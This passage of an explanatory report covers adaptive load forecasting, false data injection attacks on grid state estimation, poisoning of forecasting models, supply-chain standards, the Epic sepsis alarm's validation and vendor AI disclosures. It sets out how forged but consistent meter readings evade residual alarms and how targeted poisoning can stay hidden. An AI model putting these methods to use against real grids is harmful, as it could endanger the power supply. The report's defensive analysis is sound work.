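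A forecasting model can start to fail because people's electricity use has changed or because someone has corrupted the model's data. The forecast errors may look the same in both cases, but the model should learn quickly from the new data only if electricity use has really changed. If the data are false, the operator has to keep them away from the model.

### The French lockdown of 2020

When France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, businesses closed, electricity demand fell, and weekday consumption came to resemble a Saturday's. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested how well different models forecast demand during this period. All three researchers work for the French utility EDF, which mainly forecasts demand with a generalised additive model. This kind of model adds up separate effects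 fitted to past data, here those of the day of the week, temperature, time of year, and demand one day and one week earlier.

The model's training data covered January 2012 to August 2019. In the months before the lockdown, its forecasts missed actual demand by 1.39% on average. In the first month of lockdown the error rose to 4.83%, and experts had to correct forecasts by hand.

The model kept predicting too much demand during lockdown, even though the previous day's demand was one of its inputs. When Obst and colleagues refitted it to lockdown data, only the coefficients for past demand changed much. Among those for individual days of the week, Monday's fell the most and Saturday's rose. One reason for the error, then, was that the original model had learned to expect a jump in demand at the start of the working week, which no longer happened during lockdown.

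To help the model recover, they added a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as readings arrive. The filter kept the shape of each learned effect but adjusted its size after every forecast error. Reduced to a single estimate θ and a new reading y, the update is

θ_new = θ + K(y − θ), where K = P / (P + σ²)

P measures how uncertain the estimate is, and σ² measures how noisy the readings are. A large P makes K close to 1, so the estimate moves most of the way to the new reading. In one version of the filter, the researchers raised P sharply at the start of the lockdown so that the filter would rely less on earlier data.

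| Model | Error before lockdown | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| With Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| With Kalman filter and declared break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Every day forecast as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix of twelve models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The mix gave more weight to models that had recently improved its forecasts. The Saturday model was poor by itself, but its forecasts were too low while the others were too high, so adding it cut the mix's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%.

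Obst and colleagues also adjusted a French model with data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. The adjusted model did best in the first two days, with a typical error of 1,984 MW against 3,005 MW for the standard model. It later became the worse of the two because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

All these errors are somewhat lower than an operator would have achieved, because the researchers used recorded temperatures instead of weather forecasts. They also knew when the break had happened. Without a declared break, the filter achieved only a little over half as much improvement in the first month. The rest came from a public announcement that almost everyone would stay at home, which was not part of the demand data.

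### The cost of learning quickly

Obst and colleagues describe a trade-off between reacting quickly to a change and forecasting well in stable periods. They had no reason to doubt their readings, but if readings may be false, reacting quickly becomes dangerous as well as noisy.

Suppose the estimate is 60,000 MW and a reading of 54,000 MW arrives. The estimate falls by 300 MW if K is 0.05 and by 3,000 MW if K is 0.5. If the drop is real, the higher K gives a much more accurate estimate, but if an attacker has falsified the reading, it introduces ten times the error, and the operator may schedule too little generation.

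A persistent attacker can mislead a slow filter too. With K fixed at 0.1, the estimate absorbs 65% of a constant false shift after ten readings (1 − 0.9^10). The gap between forecast and reading shrinks as this happens, so an alarm triggered by forecast errors may stop just as the forecast becomes badly wrong. A mix of models offers little protection, because its members are scored against the same false readings and the one that follows them fastest gets more weight.

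### State estimation and the residual test

Grid operators have long checked readings against each other. A control centre receives measurements of power flows and voltages, and calculates the most likely condition of the whole grid from them. Staff use the result to decide, for example, whether the grid could survive the loss of a generator. In its simplified linear form, this state estimation starts from

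z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x the unknown state (the voltage angle at each substation), e the measurement errors, and H a matrix that describes how the grid's connections turn a state into readings. There are more readings than unknowns, so the calculation finds the state that fits them best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the readings and the values implied by the best estimate. If its length ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the control centre suspects a bad measurement.

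In a simple example, three identical lines connect three substations, A, B and C, to one another. The flow on each line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. A's angle is set at zero, B's is 50 and C's is 30, in units where a difference of 1 means 1 MW. The meters should then read 50 MW from B to A, 30 from C to A and 20 from B to C.

Now suppose the last meter breaks and reads 32. No pair of angles fits all three readings. The best fit gives flows of 54, 26 and 28. The readings differ from these by −4, 4 and 4, so the residual is about 6.9. This exceeds a threshold of 5, so the control centre gets an alarm.

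### False readings that agree with each other

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the full version of a paper from 2009, showed how an attacker can avoid that alarm. The attacker chooses a false change c to the state and adds exactly the readings that such a change would produce, a = Hc. Substituting z + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c, and the new residual is

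(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same as before the attack. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026), a study of attacks produced by generative models, starts from the same result. In the small grid, an attacker who wants B's angle to look like 62 adds 12 to the readings for the flows from B to A and from B to C. The meters then read 62, 30 and 32, which are consistent with each other. Lowering the threshold would not help, because it would cause more false alarms without making an alarm any more likely during the attack than at other times.

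In simulations on a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that an attacker could usually set one chosen state variable to a false value by controlling 10 meters. The attacker also has to know the grid's current connections, which maintenance and faults often change. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations, and experienced staff might notice that something was wrong. The linear model becomes less accurate on large grids, so attacks designed with it may have less effect there.

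Protecting some meters can rule out these attacks. If the attacker cannot change a meter, the corresponding entry of Hc must be zero. In the small grid, protecting only the meter between B and C is not enough, because the attacker can raise both angles by 12 without changing that flow. Protecting any two of the three meters forces c to be zero. In general, the protected meters must determine the state on their own, which takes at least as many meters as unknowns. For the 300-node grid, that means at least 299 meters, or more than a quarter of the total.

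### Learned detectors and changes to the grid

Because so much protection is expensive, researchers have also trained detectors on past readings. A false state may satisfy every equation and still be unusual for the time of day, day of the week and season. A learned detector can detect this, but a real change can look just as unusual.

*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) tests how well detectors of false data injection work after a grid's connections change, as they do whenever an operator takes a line out of service. The performance of a detector trained on raw readings collapsed. A rule trained on the size of the residual kept an average F1 score above 0.98 without retraining, on four standard test grids with 14 to 118 nodes.

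This is consistent with the algebra above because the attacks in this test were not exact. Deep learning models generated them to target the full nonlinear equations. They stayed below the usual alarm threshold, but their residuals still differed on average from normal ones. Liu, Wu and Liu prove that this difference persists when the connections change, provided the attack meets a mathematical condition. A rule that uses only the residual cannot detect an exact attack of the form Hc in the linear model, because such an attack leaves the residual unchanged.

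They also changed the connections within each grid, which is an easier test than moving a detector from one utility's grid to another's. As with the water detectors, a detector with a high F1 score can still raise too many false alarms. A detector with 98% recall and a 2% false alarm rate would have an F1 score of 0.98 on a test set split evenly between normal and attacked readings. At a control centre that estimates the grid's state every five minutes, it would raise about six false alarms a day.

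Attackers can learn from past readings too. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that uses an autoencoder to learn the patterns in genuine readings, so the attacker does not need the grid's technical parameters. This reduces one of the obstacles that Liu, Ning and Reiter described. The proposed defence checks readings around closed loops of the network. In the small grid, the flow from B to A should equal the flow from B to C plus the flow from C to A. The check requires a map of the connections but not precise line data, and it can catch an attacker whose learned patterns are slightly off. An exact attack would still pass, because its readings also satisfy the loop equations.

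### Telling real change from false data

When forecasts fail or a detector raises an alarm, an operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect readings. Some of this evidence comes from physics, because any power that people consume must also be supplied.

| Check | If demand has really fallen | If the readings are false |
|---|---|---|
| Generation plus net imports, minus losses | Has fallen by the same amount | Has not changed |
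| Grid frequency after operators reduce generation to match | Stays near its target | Drops, because consumption is still high |
| Meters on a separate network | Agree with the fall | Disagree, unless the attacker controls them too |
| Place and timing | Many areas, after a known event such as a lockdown | A few meters or one data link, perhaps after a software change |

The first check works only if different meters measure demand and generation. If staff suspect that connections have changed, they can look at switching records or phone the substation. None of these checks is conclusive by itself, and an attacker may time false readings to coincide with a real event.

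Until the question is settled, an operator can run a frozen copy of the model beside one that keeps learning, and store the new data separately. However, forecasts can be less accurate during the wait. In the first month of the French lockdown, the standard model's error was 2.1 percentage points higher than that of the filter with a declared break. At a demand of 50,000 MW, this difference is about 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

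### Poisoned training data

A false reading can distort the next day's forecast, because the model uses the previous day's demand as an input. The reading also stays in the records that engineers will later use to refit the model. When they refit the model on it, the false reading becomes data poisoning, and the damage may last long after the utility has removed the attacker from its network.

A careful attacker would target the few forecasts that matter most rather than make every forecast worse. Suppose poisoned data make a model underestimate demand by 10% on the ten coldest evenings of the year, when the grid has the least spare capacity. If the model's error is otherwise 1.39%, the yearly average rises only to about 1.6%, which looks like ordinary variation.

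Engineers can start with data provenance, a record of which meter produced each reading and what has happened to the reading since. If they discover that an attacker controlled a meter from March to June, they can use this record to find and remove the meter's readings from those months. As in water plants, authentication would protect readings after they leave the meter, but it would not help if an attacker controlled the meter itself.

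Robust fitting limits how far a minority of false readings can move a model. For example, if seven of nine comparable days have demand of 60,000 MW and the other two have false readings of 51,000 MW, the mean is 58,000 MW but the median is still 60,000 MW. An attacker would have to falsify five of the nine days to move the median. However, if the lower figures were real, the median would also stay at 60,000 MW until the fifth low day. A utility that fits its models this way protects them against poisoning, but they adapt more slowly to real changes in demand, such as those during a lockdown.

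Engineers can also test each refitted model on checked reference data stored where the training system cannot change them. The test should report cold evenings and other critical conditions separately. But a useful model may fail on old data because conditions have changed. The Saturday model had an error of 8.33% before the lockdown, so a strict test would have rejected it just before it became useful. A failed test should prompt an investigation, and the decision should depend on the outside evidence.

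The control centre checks the supplier's signature on a model file before loading it, which reveals whether anyone has replaced or altered the file since the supplier signed it. This check cannot detect poisoned training data, because a supplier who unknowingly trained the model on such data would still give it a valid signature.

In that case, the utility needs to be able to roll back to an earlier version of the model. Engineers have to keep old models and the data used to train each one, because otherwise they cannot tell which version predates the attack. Rolling back after a genuine change would restore an outdated model, so it also depends on a correct diagnosis.

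### AI among the grid's security risks

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. According to Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, NERC told the Department of Energy that AI can support the grid's operation, planning and security, and said it would monitor the risks.

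NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) describes two of those risks in hypothetical scenarios. In one, poisoned data cause an automated voltage system to switch transformer settings back and forth until the grid becomes unstable and some customers lose power. In the other, false timestamps from grid sensors cause errors in a state estimator's output, which trigger unnecessary automatic emergency measures.

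NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) scored 22 security risks and ranked supply-chain compromise first and attacks on AI tools 21st. The AI risk got the same impact score as weak security at the least regulated sites, which ranked 12th, so much of the difference between them came from likelihood. Likelihood depends partly on whether similar attacks have happened before, which keeps a new kind of attack low on the list until someone carries it out. NERC advises reading the scores as broad categories. Industry respondents also ranked the AI risk low, at 18th, in a survey with 88 responses reported by Buchanan (2026) in *CIP Roadmap*.

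The roadmap concentrates on stronger logins, encrypted communications and basics such as knowing which devices are on the network, and it recommends no new standard for AI. Putting these measures first is sensible for the same reasons as in water plants, and NERC warns that advanced monitoring tools produce many ambiguous alerts when a utility lacks the basics. But ranking AI separately from the supply chain understates their overlap, because a utility could buy a poisoned forecasting model from a supplier.

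### What CIP-013 requires of suppliers and utilities

CIP-013 is NERC's standard on supply-chain security. It requires a utility to assess the security risks of a product or service when planning a purchase, and to have a process for addressing six matters with the supplier:

- telling the utility about security incidents that affect it
- coordinating the response to them
- saying when a supplier's employee should no longer have access
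- disclosing known vulnerabilities
- verifying that software and updates are genuine and unaltered
- controlling the supplier's remote access

The standard binds the utility but not the supplier, and it does not set contract terms or hold the utility responsible if the supplier breaks them. It also covers only high- and medium-impact systems, those whose failure would matter most, and NERC acknowledges that most of the operational technology used in generation and transmission now falls outside these categories.

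The current version, CIP-013-2, does not mention learned models, so whether it applies depends largely on where a model runs. NERC's definition of a protected device includes its software and data, so a learned component in a major control centre's state estimator would fall within the standard. A day-ahead forecasting model on an office server probably would not, because the central test is whether a fault could harm the grid within 15 minutes. Models on a supplier's cloud servers are harder to classify. NERC has given its project on cloud services high priority, and Buchanan reported that it was taking informal comments until 21 August 2026.

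Even where CIP-013 applies, it covers only part of the problem. Verifying that software is genuine would catch a replaced model file but not poisoned training data. The six matters do not include how the supplier collected its data, how the model performs when demand changes, or whether the utility can return to an earlier version. The standard does not require a bill of materials either. A utility that retrains a model on its own readings buys nothing, so a purchasing standard hardly applies to the result. *AI in the Control Room*, from the compliance training company HSI, points out that NERC's security standards did not anticipate AI that learns or changes frequently. It advises utilities to decide who approves a model and how to track updates.

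In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved eleven updated security standards, including CIP-013-3, to accommodate virtual machines. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), they take effect on 1 April 2028, so CIP-013-2 remains in force in late 2026.

A further revision responds to a September 2025 order in which FERC (2025) gave NERC 18 months to close gaps in its supply-chain rules. Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*, a supplier's briefing from July 2026, calls the resulting proposal CIP-013-4. According to NERC's *Project 2025-06 Industry Outreach* (2026), the changes aim to make utilities reassess supplier risks and document their decisions. They would also extend protection to other devices on the same secured network as a critical system. This could cover a forecasting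 server connected to the control centre's network, even if the server does not meet the 15-minute test. However, none of the stated aims concerns training data or retraining.

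## The sepsis alarm in American hospitals

NERC's purchasing standard leaves each utility to find out how a supplier trained a model, and there is little published evidence on how many do. There is much more evidence about hospitals. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the same machine-learned sepsis alarm. Researchers have tested it on those hospitals' patients, and national surveys cover what hospitals check for themselves.

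Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It occurs in an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. An alarm that comes a few hours before doctors would otherwise notice the condition could therefore save lives.

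### Epic's model and the Michigan test

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model multiplies facts about the patient, such as age, laboratory results and medicines ordered, by fixed weights and turns the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Hospitals could turn it on in the record system they already had, and more than half of American hospitals came to use it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

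In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the record met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's clinical criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of widespread inflammation and one of organ damage within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

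Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's model scored 0.63 at Michigan. Epic's own information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

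With the alarm set to sound at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Recall was 33% and precision 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Even that overstates the benefit, because only 183 of the 843 septic patients the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics. The alarm could have sped up treatment in at most those cases, or about one in 38 of the stays it flagged.

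Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had not done the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model on patients. The objection is fair for the recall and the number of alarms, since a hospital can choose another threshold. But a new threshold would not change the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

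*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence for the model, from a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. For about half of the 598 emergency patients, an alarm appeared in the record and also went to a pharmacist. These patients typically got antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial cannot separate the model's contribution from the pharmacist's, but it shows that an imprecise alarm can help when someone is assigned to respond to it.

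### Why Epic's figures and Michigan's differed

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. Karandeep Singh, the Michigan study's senior author, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and of little clinical use, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, usually after the patient has gone home. A code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point but not when it began, so it can't show whether a warning came early or late.

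The result depends heavily on which scores the test includes. Wong and colleagues left out scores that came after clinicians had already intervened. When they added scores from up to three hours after the onset of sepsis, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models Before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they removed every score from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

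This is partly because the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors usually place as soon as they suspect sepsis. The order raises the score, and the alarm then sounds for a patient who is already being treated. A test that counts such alarms as successes credits the model with a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

The model's performance also varies between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that, across nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, several other conditions or cancer. Cancer and its treatment can disturb blood counts and temperature, so the usual warning signs are probably less informative in these patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a recall of 14.7% and a precision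 of 7.6% in two county emergency departments in Texas.

Only the differences between hospitals are a case of distribution shift. The billing codes and the late scores were faults in what Epic trained the model to predict and in how Epic measured success. Retraining on more patients with the same codes would not have fixed either.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before, and can be trained on a hospital's own past patients. Its training target is also a clinical definition of sepsis, the Sepsis-3 criteria. Under these criteria, a patient has sepsis when doctors have ordered cultures and antibiotics for a suspected infection and a standard score of organ damage has risen by at least two points.

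Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tracked the updated model across 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, where it was already raising alarms. They set the alarm threshold at each health system to give a recall of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
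| Alarm threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alarms to check for each case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Typical warning before clinicians acted, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. When the researchers ignored scores from after clinicians had first shown signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC fell by at most 0.03. Epic therefore appears to have fixed much of the fault that Kamran and colleagues had exposed.

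The alarm burden is still heavy. The published rates imply that, counting each patient once, the model would flag about 50 patients a day at Michigan, of whom about seven would develop sepsis. If staff respond to every score above the threshold, they have to check 35 alarms for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alarms for eight hours reduces the number considerably, but Wong and colleagues point out that it cannot make the alarms more accurate.

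The last row of the table deserves more attention than the AUROC. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because those early scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. A hospital would reasonably count these patients as missed, since they had no usable warning. Counting them that way lowers the recall at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

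The definition of sepsis is a problem here too. It requires cultures and antibiotics, so septic patients whom doctors never treated count as not having sepsis. An alarm can also prompt a doctor to order both, which helps make the alarm look correct. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably when hospitals adopted the new version. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. All four hospital systems had tuned the model beforehand, so the study provides no evidence about hospitals that skip that step.

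In a statement to Vaidya, an Epic spokesperson cited this study as independent validation and said that Epic already advises customers to test and customise models locally. Local testing matters because hospitals can need different thresholds. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught far fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the repaired version, according to figures Epic gave the researchers. More than 100 organisations still used the original, almost three years after its replacement came out.

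### What hospitals check for themselves

Local validation means testing a model on the hospital's own patients. Staff can run it silently, so that it calculates scores but raises no alarms, and compare the scores with what happened to each patient. They have to decide what counts as sepsis, discard scores calculated after treatment began, and choose a threshold that produces no more alarms than they can handle. They need to repeat the test later because patients and clinical habits change (drift). A silent run becomes harder once doctors depend on the alarm, which is why the four health systems could not run both versions silently.

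In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) used the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey on information technology to measure how common such testing is. The survey covers all kinds of predictive models, including sepsis alarms.

| | Share |
|---|---|
| Hospitals that used predictive models | 65% |
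| Of these: got models from the supplier of their record system | 79% |
| Of these: tested models for accuracy on local data | 61% |
| Of these: tested models for bias on local data | 44% |

By these figures, about a quarter of all American hospitals used predictive models without reporting a local test of accuracy. Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they built some themselves, belonged to a larger health system or had high operating margins.

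A later federal data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, reported that the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% to 71% in a year. Among those hospitals, about four in five evaluated models for accuracy, a similar share evaluated them after deployment, and about three in four checked for bias. These shares are so much higher than Nong and colleagues' that improvement probably does not explain the whole difference. Small, rural and independent hospitals were again behind, this time in using predictive models at all.

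Money and staff are the obvious reasons why small hospitals test less, but they also have too few patients. To estimate a recall of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92 cases of sepsis

A hospital with 3,000 visits a year and the four-system study's sepsis rate of 3.3% would need most of a year to collect that many. Checking recall equally well for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients would take more than nine years. Hospitals of this size would have to pool their results or rely on tests at hospitals with similar patients.

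The surveys recorded whether hospitals tested their models, but not how they tested them or what they found. A hospital could truthfully have reported testing Epic's original model for accuracy even if it had checked the model against billing codes and counted scores from after treatment, and its result might have looked as good as Epic's. The surveys also did not cover security, such as who could alter a model or its input data, or whether anyone could find out why a model had missed a patient, or whether the hospital could return to an earlier version. They therefore cannot show how hospitals weigh protection against accuracy when choosing a product. Many hospitals may never have made that choice separately, because most users get their models from the company that supplies their records system.

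### The federal label for predictive models

Since January 2025, a federal rule has given hospitals some of the information they would need for such a choice. The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the developer of a certified product that includes a predictive model must disclose 31 facts about the model, even if another company built it.

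The 31 facts, which work like a label, include who built and funded the model, which patients it is intended for, its known limits, its training data, how the developer validated it and how it will be maintained. Developers must also analyse and manage the model's risks, including those to safety and security, and publish a summary of how they do so.

ONC proposed removing the label in December 2025 and issued the final rule removing it, HTI-5, in October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. It ends the requirements to disclose, to keep the disclosures current and to manage risk, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The government estimates that the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, will save $1.55 billion.

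Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for removing the label: clinicians rarely opened it while caring for patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments on the label opposed its removal. Some commenters said its real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers of electronic health records, welcomed several of ONC's changes but said it was still evaluating the rule.

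The commenters have the stronger argument. A doctor on a night shift has no use for a description of training data, but someone planning a local test needs to know what the developer counted as sepsis. Still, a label contains only what the developer reports. Epic published accuracy figures for its first model, and outside researchers had to find out how much those figures depended on late scores.

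A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract, and large health systems have the lawyers and bargaining power to do so. The small independent hospitals that test least would have gained most from a label they didn't have to request. Nonalgorithmic also notes that the discrimination rule is the only federal safeguard for many predictive tools inside record systems, because those tools fall outside the FDA's review. The rule doesn't require anyone to find out why an alarm missed a patient.

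### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

Models that the FDA does review as medical devices are hard to repair quickly, because a maker normally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required a new application, makers would have a reason to leave a model alone while its accuracy declined.

Congress gave the FDA a way round this in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its original application, and once the FDA has authorised it, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* asks for three parts:

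1. **The changes:** what the maker intends to alter, and whether the change will apply everywhere or differ between sites.
2. **The method:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against limits set in advance and release the update.
3. **The impact:** the benefits and risks of each change, and how the tests will control the risks.

The maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it every year on each hospital's own records. The plan could require the new version to match the old one's recall and precision on patients from a later period. The test could count only scores from before treatment and report results for cancer patients separately. If the new version failed, the old one would stay in use. A change outside the plan, such as extending the alarm to children, would need a new application.

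Such a plan makes repairs faster and requires the maker to decide in advance what counts as a successful repair. Its value depends on its tests. If the plan measured success against billing codes, one update after another could pass without the alarm sounding any earlier. Epic's move to a new type of model with a new definition of sepsis might also be too large a change for such a plan.

Every update makes the hospital's last local test less relevant. The hospital needs notice of a new version and time to run it silently before it starts raising alarms. The hospital also needs to record which version produced each score. Otherwise, staff investigating a patient whom the alarm missed may spend weeks testing a model that was not running at the time.

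## How buyers compare AI products when sellers supply the evidence

When the federal label for predictive models ends, hospitals will have to ask sellers for the same information themselves. Many American local governments already ask vendors to fill in a questionnaire, called the AI FactSheet, before buying an AI product. Researchers published a study of the answers in April 2026. The products include chatbots for residents, tools that review permit applications and software that spots urban blight. Few of them could cause a death, but city officials, like utility engineers choosing a forecasting model, get most of their information about a product from the company selling it.

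### What vendors wrote on the FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, created the FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as the system's purpose, training data and performance, and how the vendor governs it. More than 300 public organisations and hundreds of vendors have used it. The coalition keeps a public registry of completed FactSheets, and its reviewers mainly check the answers for completeness rather than accuracy.

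In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific information), using criteria from the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One wrote that its data were "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Ten got the middle score, but even they rarely said where their data came from. For example, one had trained a permit tool on past files from municipalities it did not name. A city could not tell from that answer whether the files resembled its own, so it could not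 judge the risk of distribution shift.

Performance reporting was no better. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no results, although 18 of these named a measure the vendor could have reported. Others gave a figure without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, and none got the top score. Some vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time needed to write a report. Promotional language was common. One vendor promised to "revolutionize government operations", and another offered "always-available, tireless, and patient support".

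The vendors had reasons for limiting what they disclosed. Public records laws might let a competitor obtain whatever a vendor told a government, and one vendor described its methods as "our edge". Many built their products on another company's model and could not see its training data. Most of the vendors interviewed were small companies, which valued the registry as free publicity.

### How agencies used the answers

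Some agency staff wanted little technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city cared only about how the product would solve the problem. Others wanted to know what data a system had learned from and whether it would keep learning from the city's records. When the FactSheet lacked this information, agencies often relied on certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's security controls. These certificates describe how the company is run, so they provide little information about how its model behaves.

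The FactSheet was more useful for starting conversations with vendors. When a vendor writes that its staff review outputs for bias, an agency can ask who reviews them and what happens next. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. The vendor and the agency then worked on the system together. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore advise agencies to keep using the FactSheet, but to base technical judgements on audits, trials and tests. They also advise the coalition against certifying products based on FactSheets alone.

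All the interviewees came from organisations involved with the coalition, so they were probably more open than the average vendor or buyer. But a vendor might disclose more to a private utility under a confidentiality agreement than to a city that publishes the answers.

### Hidden quality and what sellers spend money on

Accuracy is hard to judge from a FactSheet, but a buyer can measure it. A city with a few thousand past cases whose correct answers are known can run two products on them and see which makes fewer mistakes. But most assurance evidence (what a seller can show about failure modes, monitoring, security and repair) concerns events that haven't happened yet. Before signing a contract, a buyer cannot observe whether the seller will find the cause of a failure two years later. The buyer may never learn that a product had a backdoor if nobody triggers it.

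The economist George Akerlof analysed this kind of market in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example. Suppose half of the products on sale are well assured. Each costs $80,000 to supply and is worth $100,000 to a buyer. The rest cost $30,000 and are worth $40,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70,000. Sellers of well-assured products can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Knowing that only poorly assured products remain, buyers then pay no more than $40,000. Buyers and the sellers who left both lose, since a buyer who could recognise a well-assured product would have paid more than it cost to supply.

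Sellers of AI can produce the same result without leaving the market if they stop spending money on qualities that buyers can't see. A million dollars spent on accuracy improves a figure in every later bid, while the same sum spent on better logs or a cleaner record of training data may not win any contracts. Honest disclosure can even hurt the seller. Two of the FactSheets described chatbots for office staff. One vendor reported that its chatbot gave correct and relevant answers 79.5% of the time, against a target of 90%. The other wrote only that its product had shown "high accuracy" in internal tests. The first vendor disclosed more, but a hurried buyer might well prefer the second.

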